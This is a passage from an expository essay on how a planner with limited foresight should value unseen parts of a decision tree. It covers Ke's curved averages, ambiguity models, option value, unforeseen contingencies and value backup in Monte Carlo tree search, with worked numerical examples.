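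The same formula makes θ hard to choose, because its effect depends on the units of utility. When θ = 2, doubling every number in {0, 1.5, 3} raises the entropic value only from 0.52 to 0.55, whereas the square root's value doubles. The planner's choices don't fix a scale for utility, so "θ = 2" has no definite meaning until someone picks one. The entropic value also can never exceed the worst branch by more than ln(n)/θ, where n is the number of branches. With three branches and θ = 2 that limit is 0.55, so raising the two better endings of {0, 1.5, 3} to a million each would add almost nothing. A planner that adopts a large θ to protect against rare large losses gives up nearly all sensitivity to good outcomes wherever it can see a bad one.

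### Risk aversion is a separate matter

The utilities already account for ordinary risk aversion, so f has no effect on lotteries. Every planner in the table values a lottery that gives 0, 1.5 or 3 with equal probability at 1.5. The planner with the square root values the unseen subtree {0, 1.5, 3} at 0.97, so it would rather have the ending drawn at random than choose it later itself.

The two kinds of caution add up. Take again the person whose utility for money is its square root, and who values a coin toss between £100 and nothing at £25. Suppose they also use the square root as f. An unseen choice between £100 and nothing has endings with utilities 10 and 0, and their curved average is 2.5, the utility of £6.25. The coin toss pays £50 on average, and the person values it at only £25 because of an attitude to chance that they may have good reason to hold. They value the unseen choice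 even lower, at £6.25, because they also dislike being unable to predict whether they will pick £100 over nothing.

### When more convexity or more foresight makes things worse

In Ke's model, a planner does not always do better when f moves closer to the maximum or when κ increases, even though it picks its own branches. Ke gives a counterexample for each.

The one for f uses a planner with κ = 0 and the tree {{{3, 1}, 4}, {2, 4 + ε}}, where ε is a small positive number. The table uses ε = 0.1.

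| | f(u) = u | f(u) = u² |
|---|---|---|
| {3, 1} | 2 | 2.24 |
| {{3, 1}, 4} | 3 | 3.24 |
| {2, 4.1} | 3.05 | 3.23 |
| Final result | 4.1 | 4 |

The planner that uses the plain average chooses {2, 4.1} and gets 4.1. With u², the 3 in {3, 1} raises the other option's value just enough that the planner chooses it, but the planner then takes the 4 and never uses the 3. The mistake is small, since u² makes the planner choose wrongly only when ε is below about 0.12.

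A planner with more foresight can get a worse result. In the tree {{3, {2, 4.4}}, {2, 4}}, a planner with κ = 0 got 4.4 and one with κ = 1 got only 4. This tree is Ke's other example with ε = 0.4. With κ = 1 and the plain average, the two options are worth 3 + ε/2 and 4, so the planner chooses the wrong one for any ε below 2. With ε = 1.9, it would pass up an ending worth 5.9 for one worth 4. This happens because it now values {2, 4} by its best ending but still values {2, 4 + ε} by its average, whereas the planner with κ = 0 underestimates both. A planner with κ = 2 sees the whole tree and gets 4 + ε.

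*Preference at First Sight* (2016), which models limited foresight differently, also finds that an agent who sees much further can end up with a smaller payoff. For any given tree, the problem disappears once κ is large enough or f is close enough to the maximum.

### Driving or taking a taxi

Ke's last example compares the value of a longer lookahead with the value of a more convex f. Someone has to reach a building and can either take a taxi, which has utility t, or drive. The road has a series of exits, and only the nth leads to the building. Taking that exit has utility 2 and taking any other has utility 0. Anyone who drives will find the right exit, whatever their κ and f, because they prefer to continue at each wrong one. But someone choosing at the start may not realise this, and so may take the taxi.

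Suppose one planner uses the plain average with lookahead κ. Beyond its lookahead, each stage averages the value of the rest of the road with an exit worth 0, which halves the value. This happens n − κ times, so the planner values driving at 2^κ × 2^(1−n) if n ≥ κ. A second planner has no lookahead and uses f(u) = u^γ with γ > 1. It halves u^γ instead of u, so each stage divides the value by only 2^(1/γ), and driving is worth 2^(1−n/γ). The table below uses κ = 3 for the first planner and γ = 2 for the second.

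| Distance to the exit, n | Far-sighted planner | Planner with convex f |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.063 | 0.125 |
| 12 | 0.004 | 0.031 |

The far-sighted planner is more willing to drive up to n = 5, the two planners are equally willing at n = 6, and the planner with the convex f is more willing from n = 7. In general, the switch comes at n = κγ/(γ − 1). Lookahead removes a fixed number of halvings, which is a large part of the total when the exit is near. A convex f slows the decline at every stage, so its advantage keeps growing with distance. The shape of f therefore matters more than the depth of lookahead in deep trees, but not in shallow ones.

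Both planners still do badly in the deep case. At n = 12, driving is worth 2, but either planner would choose a taxi worth 0.05 instead. To value driving at even half its true worth, the far-sighted planner would need κ = n − 1 and the other would need γ = n. In most problems, raising γ takes much less computation than raising κ, because each extra stage of lookahead multiplies the number of endings to evaluate, while changing γ adds no work.

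A concave f makes the planner less willing to drive at any distance. With the square root and no lookahead, driving is worth 2^(1−2n) when the exit is n stages away, or 1/32 at three stages.

Nothing in Ke's model makes up for this. At each step the planner takes the branch it values most, and that value is at least as high as any average over the branches. When its lookahead moves forward, it replaces an average with a maximum, which cannot lower the value. So the value of the planner's position never falls as it moves through the tree, and the planner always ends up with at least what it expected at the start, which leaves no disappointment for caution to prevent. A concave f can still lead to a better ending by luck, as the plain average did against u², but a general argument for concavity has to rest on things the model leaves out, such as chance events, opponents or the planner's own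 mistakes.

### Caution when the probabilities are unknown

Economists were already using a formula like Ke's for ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2005) builds its theory around a kind of example that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. Event A has probability 1/3, and events B and C share the other 2/3 in unknown proportions. A person may prefer a bet on A to the same bet on B, yet prefer a bet on "B or C" to one on "A or C". The first preference suggests that B has a probability below 1/3, and the second suggests the same about C. But the two probabilities must add up to 2/3, so no single set of probabilities explains both choices.

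Gilboa and Schmeidler had explained such choices in 1989 with maxmin expected utility. In their theory, a person has a set of possible probability distributions, calculates an option's expected utility under each one, and values the option at the lowest result. The smooth model of Klibanoff and colleagues also starts with the expected utility under each distribution, but it then takes a curved average of the results, weighted by distribution, with φ in the role of f.

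Suppose an unseen subtree leads to either 0 or 3, and two advisers put the chance of getting the 3 at 20% and 80%. The expected utilities are 0.6 and 2.4, so the maxmin value is 0.6. With equal weights, the smooth model gives 1.5 if φ is linear, 1.35 if it is the square root and 0.93 if it is −exp(−2x). If a third adviser, whom the planner gives a weight of only 1%, puts the chance at 5%, the maxmin value drops to 0.15 because the rule ignores weights. With the exponential φ, the smooth value falls only to 0.91.

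The smooth model gives Ke's formula if branches replace advisers and all the weights are equal. The theorems also match. Klibanoff and colleagues prove that, given the same utilities and beliefs, one person is more averse to ambiguity than another exactly when the first person's φ is a concave transformation of the second's. They measure this aversion by −φ″/φ′, and maxmin is the limit as that measure goes to infinity. The models differ in what the person is unsure about. Advisers can disagree about something the planner doesn't know, and one of them may be right. In Ke's model, the planner acts as if it will choose at random, though it never does.

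The three theories need different information to set the degree of caution. Maxmin needs the least, only a list of the probability distributions that the planner considers possible, but the degree of caution then depends entirely on that list. A planner that knows nothing about {0, 1.5, 3} and admits every distribution over its endings will value it at 0. Klibanoff and colleagues object that the list reflects both the planner's evidence and its attitude to uncertainty, so if the planner adds a pessimistic distribution, an observer cannot tell whether it has learned something or become more cautious.

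The smooth model needs the list of distributions, a weight for each, and φ. Since φ describes an attitude and not a belief, one could in principle measure it with simple bets and reuse it in other problems. In 2010, Epstein used Ellsberg-style thought experiments to argue that the model doesn't really separate attitudes from beliefs. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, a reply to Epstein, argues that it does and that φ can still be measured. But for a planner that cannot see into a subtree, the weights may be harder to get than φ.

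In Ke's theory, the shape of the tree determines the weights, so the designer only has to choose f. A person's f can be measured from their choices, but a designer has no choices to measure and must pick one. With an entropic value, the designer also has to fix the scale of utility before picking θ. Marthe and colleagues make picking θ easier by calculating the best policy for every value of θ at once. The best policy changes at only a finite number of values, and the designer can choose among the resulting policies with a more familiar criterion, such as the probability of falling below some threshold. In the running example with κ = 0, the policy changes twice. As θ falls from zero, the planner starts to enter the middle option at θ ≈ −0.13, and at θ ≈ −0.73 it switches from taking the 2 there to going on to the 3. Both values are negative, so the planner takes the sure 1.8 at every cautious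 (positive) θ.

It would be better to base f on how the planner will behave when it reaches the unseen part. Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) ran an experiment in which people had to reason only about their own future actions. In the model that best explained the results, people expect to make more mistakes when their later options have more similar payoffs. Such a person would expect to choose wrongly much more often from {2.8, 2.9, 3} than from {0, 1.5, 3}. This counts against the equal weights in Ke's formula, at least if they are read as a belief about later choices. It also weakens the case for a concave f, since choosing an option worth 2.9 over one worth 3 loses only 0.1.

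Another agent, or chance, may make the choice instead of the planner. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) point out in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* that the maximum is the right aggregator when the other agent shares the planner's goals, the minimum when its goals are opposite, and the expected value when chance decides. Changing f lets a curved average match or approach all three. A planner that knows which case it faces has a reason for its degree of caution that Ke's axioms cannot provide.

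## What the unseen future may contain

Suppose a planner can take a certain payoff of 1 or move on to a set of possible payoffs, {−10, 0, 3}, that lies beyond its lookahead. The value of the set depends on who or what will pick from it.

| Who or what picks | Rule | Value of {−10, 0, 3} |
|---|---|---|
| The planner, seeing all three endings on arrival | maximum | 3 |
| Chance, with equal probabilities | plain average | −2.33 |
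| An opponent who wants the planner to do badly | minimum | −10 |

The planner should move on if it will pick for itself, and take the sure 1 in the other two cases. In Ke's trees the planner makes every choice, so the notation cannot distinguish these cases, and a planner with a given f and κ values the set the same way in all three.

When chance picks the ending, the endings may not be equally likely. If the −10 has a probability of 1%, the 0 has 29% and the 3 has 70%, the set is worth 2, and the planner should move on. The future may also hold outcomes that the planner cannot describe, and then it doesn't have a complete list of endings to apply any of these rules to.

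### The planner's own later choices

Ke's planner values an unseen subtree as if it will choose at random there, without accounting for the fact that its lookahead will move forward. A planner that accounts for this can value the subtree more highly, because it expects to be able to tell which branch is best when it arrives, even though it cannot tell yet. The set {−10, 0, 3} contains only final outcomes, so the planner will get the 3.

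A planner deserves less credit for choosing well in a deeper subtree, because when it gets there it will still see only part of what follows. It also cannot work out exactly what it will do there. Ke makes this point about the "multiselves" approach, which treats the planner as a series of selves, each of which takes the next few selves' strategies as given. The second self's strategy depends on that of a self beyond the first self's lookahead, so it is unclear how the first self could know the second self's strategy. The planner can still be confident that it will choose fairly well later, even if it doesn't know what it will choose.

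One simple way to express this is with an error rate. Suppose that on arrival the planner takes the best branch with probability 1 − q, and with probability q it picks one of the branches at random, which may still turn out to be the best one. The set is then worth

(1 − q) × 3 + q × (−7/3) = 3 − (16/3)q

Moving on is worth more than the sure 1 when (16/3)q is less than 2, so the planner should move on only if q is below 0.375. At q = 0.375, it picks at random 37.5% of the time and a third of those picks land on the 3, so it ends up on a wrong branch a quarter of the time.

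With q = 0 this rule is full backward induction, and with q = 1 it is the plain average. The values in between matter most in deep trees. In Ke's taxi example, a driver must choose correctly between two branches twelve times to reach the twelfth exit, so driving is worth 2(1 − q/2)¹². If q is 0.1, that is 1.08. The plain average with no lookahead gives 0.0005, which would be correct only for a driver who tossed a coin at every exit.

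The error-rate rule lacks the regrouping property, so it isn't one of Ke's curved averages. With q = 0.5, {{0, 3}, {1, 2}} is worth 2.125, while {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} is worth 2.25. This difference makes sense for a planner that makes mistakes. If it gets the first choice right in the second tree, it will get at least 2, whereas in the first tree it could still end up with 0. Ke's axioms therefore exclude a planner that accurately allows for its own errors, at least if its errors are of this kind.

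Random picks are probably too harsh a model of error, since few planners would take a −10 as readily as a 0. Suppose instead that the planner picks each branch with probability proportional to exp(λu), where u is the branch's value and a larger λ means the planner is better at telling good branches from bad ones. The set is then worth more than 1 as long as λ is above about 0.16. At that level the planner still picks a wrong branch 43% of the time, but the set is worth about 1 because the planner picks the −10 only 7% of the time.

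A planner could estimate its error rate from its own record. One can also test whether people's expectations about their later choices are accurate, by comparing the sets of options they choose now with what they later pick from those sets. *Preference for flexibility and random choice* (2013) gives the conditions under which the two kinds of choice are consistent, so that a person correctly anticipates what they will do. It also gives the conditions under which the person completely overlooks some of the circumstances that arise when they later choose.

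### Keeping options open

The planner usually won't know the values of later options until it reaches them. Suppose it will have a choice between staying put, which is worth 0, and a venture, which is worth either 3 or −10, each with probability ½. It will find out the venture's value before it chooses. If it had to commit now, it would stay put, because the venture's expected value is −3.5. If it can wait, it will take the venture only when it is worth 3, so the choice is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. That is better than a sure 1, even though neither option has an expected value above 0.

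This holds in general. If X₁, …, Xₙ are the uncertain values of the later options, then

E[max(X₁, …, Xₙ)] ≥ max(E[X₁], …, E[Xₙ])

where E stands for the expected value. However things turn out, the best option is worth at least as much as any particular one. Averaging over all the ways things could turn out preserves this, so the expected maximum is at least as large as each option's expected value, including the largest. The two sides are equal only if a single option is always best, or tied for best.

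Economists have a theory of people who value options because they are unsure what they will want. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied how people rank sets of options when they will later pick one option from the set. In the preferences he studied, a set is at least as good as any of its subsets, and two sets combined may be strictly better than either alone. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate the idea with someone who must choose now the menu for a dinner several months away. If she knew which dish she would choose that evening, a menu with fish and steak would be no better than a menu with only that dish. So if she strictly prefers the menu with both to either single-dish menu, she must be unsure what she will want.

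Under mild conditions, Kreps showed that such a person values a menu x as

V(x) = Σₛ max U(b, s)

where s runs over the ways her tastes might turn out, and the maximum is over the dishes b on the menu. The theory doesn't start from a list of these possible tastes. It infers them from her choices between menus. Kreps later proposed, in 1992, that this could serve as a model of unforeseen contingencies, because a person may not know what could happen and still know that it could change what she wants.

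For a planner with limited foresight, s can stand for what the branches turn out to be worth once the planner can see them. The planner learns about the branches by getting closer to them, and neither its tastes nor anything in the tree needs to change.

Kreps's original result left the list of possible tastes undetermined. Dekel and colleagues give an example with three dishes and a person who prefers longer menus, whatever dishes are on them. One list that explains her choices has three possible tastes. Under each taste, a different dish is worth 2 and the others are worth 1. Menus of one, two and three dishes then have values of 4, 5 and 6. On another list, each taste gives the dishes values of 2, 1 and 0 in a different order, and the menus have values of 3, 5 and 6. Both lists rank the menus by length, so we can't tell from her choices which is right.

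Dekel and colleagues solve this by including lotteries in the menus. Suppose a menu offers the first dish and a coin toss between the second and third. Under the first list, adding a coin toss between the first and second dishes is worthless, because the menu's total value is 5 with or without it. Under the second list, the addition raises the total from 4.5 to 5. If the person's later tastes follow expected utility, choices of this kind identify a single list, and its size measures how uncertain she is about the future.

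Kreps's assumption about sets conflicts with Ke's axioms. If one outcome is better than another, Ke's planner values a set containing both strictly less than the better outcome alone when the set lies beyond its foresight, while Kreps's planner values the set at least as much. They differ because Ke's planner acts as if it might be unable to ignore the worse option later, whereas Kreps's knows it will choose what it then likes best.

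The conflict is strongest when f is concave. The table below shows two branches worth 1.5 − d and 1.5 + d for increasing values of d.

| d | Planner picks on arrival | Plain average | Curved average, f = √u | Opponent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.46 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 |

If the planner will be able to evaluate every branch in a set before choosing one, a wider spread of values makes the set better, because the planner can choose a high-value branch and ignore the low-value ones. A concave f penalizes the set for that spread, so it is the wrong way to handle differences between these branches.

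Caution can still be a reasonable response to what the planner won't control. In the venture example, the planner will end up with 3 or 0, depending on how the venture turns out. A cautious planner can take the maximum in each case and then apply f to the two results. With the entropic value and θ = 2, the choice is worth 0.35 instead of 1.5. That is still above the 0 from committing to stay put, as it would be for any increasing f. Caution reduces the value of an open option but can't make it negative, as long as the planner takes the maximum first.

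Option value matters most when one of the available steps is irreversible. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed this problem in 1974. Suppose developing a valley will turn out to be worth either 4 more than preserving it or 2 less, with equal probability. The expected gain is 1, so a planner that looks only at expected values will develop it now. If waiting a year would reveal which case holds, the planner could develop only in the good case, for an expected gain of 2. Waiting is better unless the delay loses more than 1. Replacing an uncertain future with its expected value makes irreversible steps look better than they are, even to a risk-neutral planner.

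The benefit of having several options depends on how independently their values vary. If each option is equally likely to be worth 0 or 3, a single option is worth 1.5 on average. Being able to choose the better of two independent options is worth 2.25, but if the two always turn out the same, the choice is still worth only 1.5. The benefit also disappears if the planner learns nothing about the options' values before it has to choose.

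Larger sets can also be worse. Dekel and colleagues drop Kreps's assumption that flexibility never hurts, because a commitment may help against other people, an extra option may be a temptation, and a larger set may be harder to analyse. A planner that makes mistakes has a similar reason to prefer a smaller set. With the error rule above and q = 0.3, {−10, 0, 3} is worth 1.4. Without the −10, it is worth 2.55, so the planner should be willing to give up as much as 1.15 to remove that option. With q = 0, it should give up nothing to remove it.

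### Outcomes that the planner cannot describe

Kreps's model covers surprises only through their effect on what the person wants. Dekel and colleagues leave open whether someone who can foresee every possible effect on her own welfare really faces unforeseen contingencies or just behaves as if she foresaw them. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) models the unknown directly by adding an outcome that means "none of the above".

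In one example, a patient chooses between two medicines, and each may succeed, fail or have an effect that nobody has thought of. This gives nine possible states of the world, but the patient can fully describe only the four in which each medicine either succeeds or fails. The patient assigns a probability to discovering something new and a utility to whatever it turns out to be. That utility is low if the patient fears the unknown and high if the unknown excites them.

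Karni and Vierø measure that utility with bets that promise the newly discovered outcome, whatever it is, only in states where there is one, because nobody could deliver an unknown outcome if no discovery took place. Their theory extends expected utility by a single number, the utility of the unknown, written u* below.

Suppose that moving on leads to an outcome worth 3 with probability 0.9 and to something unknown with probability 0.1. If u* is the average value of the unknown outcomes, moving on is worth 2.7 + 0.1u*, which beats a guaranteed 1 when u* is above −17. To make this decision, the planner only has to judge whether u* is above or below that threshold.

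A discovery can lower or raise the probability of further discoveries. Karni and Vierø contrast the exploration of the Earth, where each new region left fewer to find, with the discovery of the structure of DNA, which raised questions that nobody could have asked before. Suppose the patient gives success a probability of 54%, failure 36% and the unknown 10%, and then learns of a side effect with a probability of 5%. The unknown might fall to 5%, leaving success and failure unchanged. But if the side effect suggests that there are others, the unknown might rise to 15%, with success falling to 48% and failure to 32%. The ratio of success to failure stays at 3 to 2 in both cases because Karni and Vierø assume that learning of a new outcome doesn't change the relative odds of the familiar ones.

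*An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends this to many periods. The tree grows much faster than an ordinary one because each discovery adds outcomes that can occur at every later stage. With two actions and one known outcome, there are 4 possibilities after one period, 38 after two and 618 after three. An ordinary tree with 4 possibilities after one period would have 16 after two and 64 after three. Such a planner can't expect a complete plan made now to remain the best one, because it may have to respond to outcomes it cannot yet name.

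Vierø's planner makes the problem manageable by treating everything it cannot yet describe as a single outcome with utility u*. The value of a plan is then

V = Σ π(s) [U(s) + βV̂(s)]

where π(s) is the probability of state s in the next period, U(s) is the expected utility received then, and β is the weight on anything that comes one period later. V̂(s) is the planner's present estimate of how it will value the rest of the plan from that state. The planner knows that its real valuation may be different once it has made new discoveries. It uses V̂ because that is the best estimate it can make with what it knows now.

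The most doubtful assumption is that u* never changes. Vierø calls it "perhaps, the most controversial" of the axioms, because it means that a planner whose discoveries have all been bad is no more afraid of the next one. Her defence is that the planner knows nothing about how good unknown outcomes tend to be, and that finding a bad one doesn't use up the supply of bad ones. This isn't very convincing, because someone who draws balls from an urn of unknown composition and puts each one back doesn't use up the supply either, but still learns what the urn contains.

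*Lost in objective translation* (Vierø, 2022) drops a different assumption, that every unknown has the same value. People may expect good surprises from one action and bad ones from another. Vierø's examples include artificial intelligence in radiology, where surprises might be welcome, and in warfare, where they might not. Sildenafil was in trials for another condition when an unexpected side effect turned it into Viagra. If a person distinguishes good unknowns from bad ones, a choice between two actions with two known outcomes has 16 possible states instead of 9. However, an outside observer can verify only that something new happened, not whether the person expected it to be good or bad. This version of the theory lets a planner use a separate u* for each branch, which is more realistic but requires more guesses.

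### A number or an interval

Epstein, Marinacci and Seo (2007) point out in *Coarse contingencies and ambiguity* that outside a laboratory it seems impossible for anyone to identify every relevant contingency in fine detail. The planner they study knows that her list of contingencies is coarse and leaves out details that could affect the outcome. If an entry on such a list covers both very good and very bad outcomes, and the planner cannot weigh them, any single value for it is arbitrary.

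Alternatively, the planner can assign the unseen part an interval of values. In the earlier example, moving on is worth 2.7 + 0.1u*. If the planner can find no good reason to prefer any value of u* between −20 and 5, moving on is worth between 0.7 and 3.2. It is then better than a sure 0.5 and worse than a sure 4, but it is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a sure 1. If the probability of something unknown could also be anywhere from 5% to 20%, the interval widens to between −1.6 and 3.4.

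Being unable to compare two options is different from finding them equally good. If the planner found moving on exactly as good as a sure 1, it would prefer a sure 1.05 to moving on. With the interval from 0.7 to 3.2, it can't compare moving on with either amount, because both are inside the interval. The interval means that the planner's evidence doesn't support any one value in it over the others. It doesn't imply that there is a correct value which the planner would find by thinking longer.

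The case for wide intervals is strongest when the planner understands little of what drives the result and has no record of success in similar situations. They are not appropriate for someone cooking a familiar dish, who knows how the ingredients behave and has made it many times, and so can safely treat the unknown as negligible.

Two options can sometimes be ranked even when the intervals of their possible values overlap. If one is worth 2 + 0.1u* and the other 1 + 0.1u*, with the same unknown u* in both, the first is better whatever u* is. The planner should compare the options under each possible value of the unknown before concluding that it can't rank them.

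Defenders of single numbers reply that the planner still has to choose. It acts as if moving on is worth less than 1 if it takes the sure 1, and more than 1 if it moves on. The planner in Vierø's *Lost in objective translation* also has to make a final choice now, so it relies on its own estimates of how good or bad the unknown outcomes will be, though Vierø accepts that these estimates may be wrong.

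The reply is right that the planner needs some way to choose, but a forced choice isn't evidence about what the unseen part is worth. A stronger argument for a single number is that gaps in the ranking can lead to losses. Suppose the planner holds a sure 1.5. It can't rank this against moving on, so it might give up the 1.5 to move on. It can't rank moving on against a sure 1 either, so it might then accept the sure 1. It has lost 0.5 without making any exchange that it ranked as worse. The planner can prevent this by always using the same number from the interval, or by remembering what it has given up and refusing anything worse.

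Postponing the decision may also help. Kraus and Sagi (1999) find that someone who can rank only some of their future decisions, but wants to be consistent over time, must value flexibility. This fits limited foresight well, since a planner that cannot rank two branches from a distance may be able to rank them when it gets closer. Postponing doesn't help when each option closes off the other.

A planner can carry both ends of each interval back through the tree. The maximum, the minimum and averages with fixed weights never fall when a branch's value rises, so the planner can calculate the low ends and the high ends separately, with about twice the computation that single numbers need. If the planner can choose between a sure 1 and a branch worth between 0.7 and 3.2, that choice is worth between 1 and 3.2. If one first move is best at every value of the unknown, the planner doesn't need to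 reduce each interval to a single number. Otherwise it does, and whether it uses the low end, the middle or something else again depends on how cautious it should be.

### Trees with several kinds of branch point

Many real problems mix all these cases. A negotiator chooses an offer, the other side responds, the market moves, and the negotiator chooses again. Each of these kinds of step needs its own rule. Taking the minimum over the other side's choices is appropriate only if its goals are opposite to the planner's. If its goals are just different, the planner needs to know what they are, since the other side may have no reason to pick the branch that is worst for the planner.

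Suppose that after the planner moves on, an opponent picks between two branches. In the left branch, the planner will choose from payoffs of −10, 0 and 3. In the right branch, a fair coin decides between 1 and 4. The left branch is worth 3 and the right branch 2.5, so the opponent picks the right branch and moving on is worth 2.5. A planner that took the plain average at every point would value moving on at 0.08 and take a sure 1 instead.

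Now suppose the planner's own choice replaces the coin, and an equal chance of each outcome replaces the planner's choice from {−10, 0, 3}. The left branch is worth −2.33 and the right branch 4, so the opponent picks the left one and moving on is worth −2.33. The numbers and their grouping are the same as before, so any aggregator f that depends only on these must give both trees the same value and cannot be right for both.

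Opponents add a further difficulty, which Ke credits to Rubinstein. Ke's planner doesn't know what it will do later, so it is unclear whether to assume that it knows what opponents who move after it will do. Rampal's players did at least take account of how well their opponent was likely to play. If an opponent picks at random with probability q and otherwise picks the branch that is worst for the planner, {−10, 0, 3} is worth −10 + (23/3)q. Even if the opponent always picks at random, that is only −7/3, which is worse than a sure 1.

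A planner that cannot see into a subtree may not know who will choose there. It could assign a probability to each possibility and average over them. Suppose the outcomes in the subtree are −10, 0 and 3, and the alternative is a sure 1. If either the planner or chance will pick, moving on is better while the probability that chance picks is below 0.375. The threshold for the planner's own error rate is the same, because a planner that errs by picking at random has the same effect as chance. If either the planner or an opponent will pick, moving on is worth 3 − 13p, where p is the probability that the opponent picks, so it is better only while p is below 2/13, or about 15%.

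The threshold is low because one mistake loses much more than the other. A planner that wrongly expects to face an opponent takes the sure 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2, while one that wrongly expects to choose for itself gets −10 instead of 1, a loss of 11. This is a good reason for caution about a subtree that others may control, but it depends on a probability that the planner may not be able to estimate well. If the planner knows only that p lies between 5% and 25%, the expected value of moving on is between −0.25 and 2.35, which could be better or worse than the sure 1.

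## How planning programs combine the values of branches

A planning program's model usually specifies whether the program, an opponent or chance picks the branch at each point in a tree. The program can then take the maximum value where it chooses, the minimum where an opponent chooses, as in chess, and the expected value where chance decides, as in some steps of a robot's plan. But few programs can search a large problem to its end, so they still have to assign values to the states where the search stops. Many also explore only a sample of the branches before that point, so the values they combine are rough estimates.

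### Random playouts

One way to value a position with little computation is to finish the game many times with random moves and average the results. Programmers call each random game a playout. Abramson (1990), in *Expected-Outcome*, proposed this average as a general measure of how good a position is. Computing it requires only the rules of the game, whereas the designer of a conventional evaluation function must also decide which features of a position matter.

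A random player takes each branch at a choice point with equal probability, so the average over playouts equals the value that Ke's rule gives with a linear f and no lookahead. For {2, {0, 1.5, 3}}, that value is 1.75.

The average over playouts approaches the subtree's expected value slowly. After 100 playouts, the standard error is about 0.09, which is too large to tell whether the subtree is worth more or less than a guaranteed 1.8. The program would need about 1,300 playouts to reduce the standard error to 0.025, half the difference between the subtree's expected value and 1.8.

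Random play is also a poor forecast of what competent players do. Suppose the opponent has twenty replies, of which one wins and the rest lose. Random playouts would put the program's chance of winning at 95%, but a competent opponent will choose the winning reply. The method can still work, because the program only has to rank its own moves correctly, and a position that is good under random play is often good under skilled play. Abramson found that a simple program that sampled random games could beat a standard evaluation function at Othello. This supports the plain average without relying on Ke's axioms, but only for games in which random and skilled play rank moves in mostly the same order.

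### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search keeps the playouts but chooses more carefully in the part of the tree that it has already explored. Dam, Klink and colleagues (2019), in *Generalized Mean Estimation in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, describe it as a loop of four steps, which the program repeats until its time runs out:

1. Selection: the program starts at the current position and moves down the tree it has built so far, picking one branch at each point, until it reaches the edge of that tree.
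2. Expansion: it adds a new position there.
3. Simulation: it runs a playout from the new position, using random moves or a simple heuristic.
4. Backup: it uses the result to update the value of every position it passed through.

The best-known version is UCT, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári introduced in 2006. During selection, UCT picks the branch with the highest score, where the score of branch i is

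average result of i + C √(ln n / nᵢ)

Here n is the number of visits to the current position, nᵢ is the number of those visits that took branch i, and C is a constant, usually √2 when results lie between 0 and 1. The second term gives a bonus to branches the program has rarely tried.

Suppose three branches have average results of 0, 0.5 and 1, and each has had ten visits. All three get the same bonus of 0.82, so the program picks the branch with an average of 1. Once that branch has had 100 visits, its bonus has shrunk to 0.31 and its total score is 1.31. The branch with an average of 0.5 now has a bonus of 0.98 and a total score of 1.48, so the program tries it again. Without the bonus, the program might abandon a good branch after a few unlucky playouts.

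In the backup step, UCT sets a position's value to the average result of all visits to it. Early on, the visits are spread fairly evenly across the branches, so this is close to Ke's plain average. Later, most visits go to the best branch and the average rises towards the maximum. For branches worth 0, 1.5 and 3, the average is 1.5 after ten visits to each, and 2.79 after 40, 60 and 900 visits respectively. Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that UCT's choice converges to the best one as the number of simulations grows.

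The average is too low at first because it includes visits that the program made only to check bad branches. Taking the maximum over the branches avoids this problem but tends to give a value that is too high, because it favors branches whose playouts have been lucky. Suppose two branches are both worth 1.5, and each playout returns 0 or 3 with equal probability. After one playout on each branch, the larger result is 2.25 on average, an overestimate of 0.75. After 100 playouts on each, the overestimate is only about 0.08.

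More playouts therefore reduce the maximum's error directly, but they reduce the average's error only to the extent that they shift visits towards the best branch. Rémi Coulom compared the two in 2006 and found that the maximum becomes more accurate than the average with enough playouts. Dam and colleagues note that programs usually use the average when there are few playouts and the maximum when there are many.

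### The power mean

Dam and colleagues proposed a rule between the two, called Power-UCT. Its value for a position is

V = (Σ (nₐ/N) Qₐᵖ)^(1/p)

where Qₐ is the value of branch a, nₐ is the number of visits to it, N is the total number of visits, and p is at least 1. All the values must be positive or zero. With p = 1 this is UCT's average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum.

| Visits to the branches worth 0, 1.5 and 3 | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = 10 | Maximum |
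|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1.5 | 1.94 | 2.69 | 3 |
| 40, 60, 900 | 2.79 | 2.87 | 2.97 | 3 |

The power mean is a curved average with f(u) = uᵖ, except that it weights branches by visits instead of equally. In Ke's theory, f represents the planner's attitude to the part of the tree it can't see. In Power-UCT, p corrects for exploratory visits, so a programmer can choose p by testing which p leads to better decisions. On standard planning benchmarks, including problems with partly hidden states, Dam and colleagues found that Power-UCT learned faster than UCT and reached better results.

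Their convergence guarantee weakens as p grows. One part of the error bound shrinks as (1/n)^(1/p), where n is the number of simulations. Cutting that part to a tenth takes 10 times as many simulations with p = 1, 100 times as many with p = 2 and 10,000 times as many with p = 4. The bound is only an upper limit, and the real error may fall much faster.

In *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues (2022) attributed much of the inefficiency of AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero to averaging the values of branches. They also showed that the power mean and a family of methods that reward varied choices are special cases of one formula with a single adjustable parameter.

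Other researchers had found gaps in the original analysis of UCT's logarithmic bonus. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2024) repaired the theory by replacing that bonus with one based on powers of the visit counts. The error at the root then falls in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations, so four times as many simulations halve the error. *Power Mean Estimation in Stochastic Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) extends the method to actions that vary continuously, such as a steering angle.

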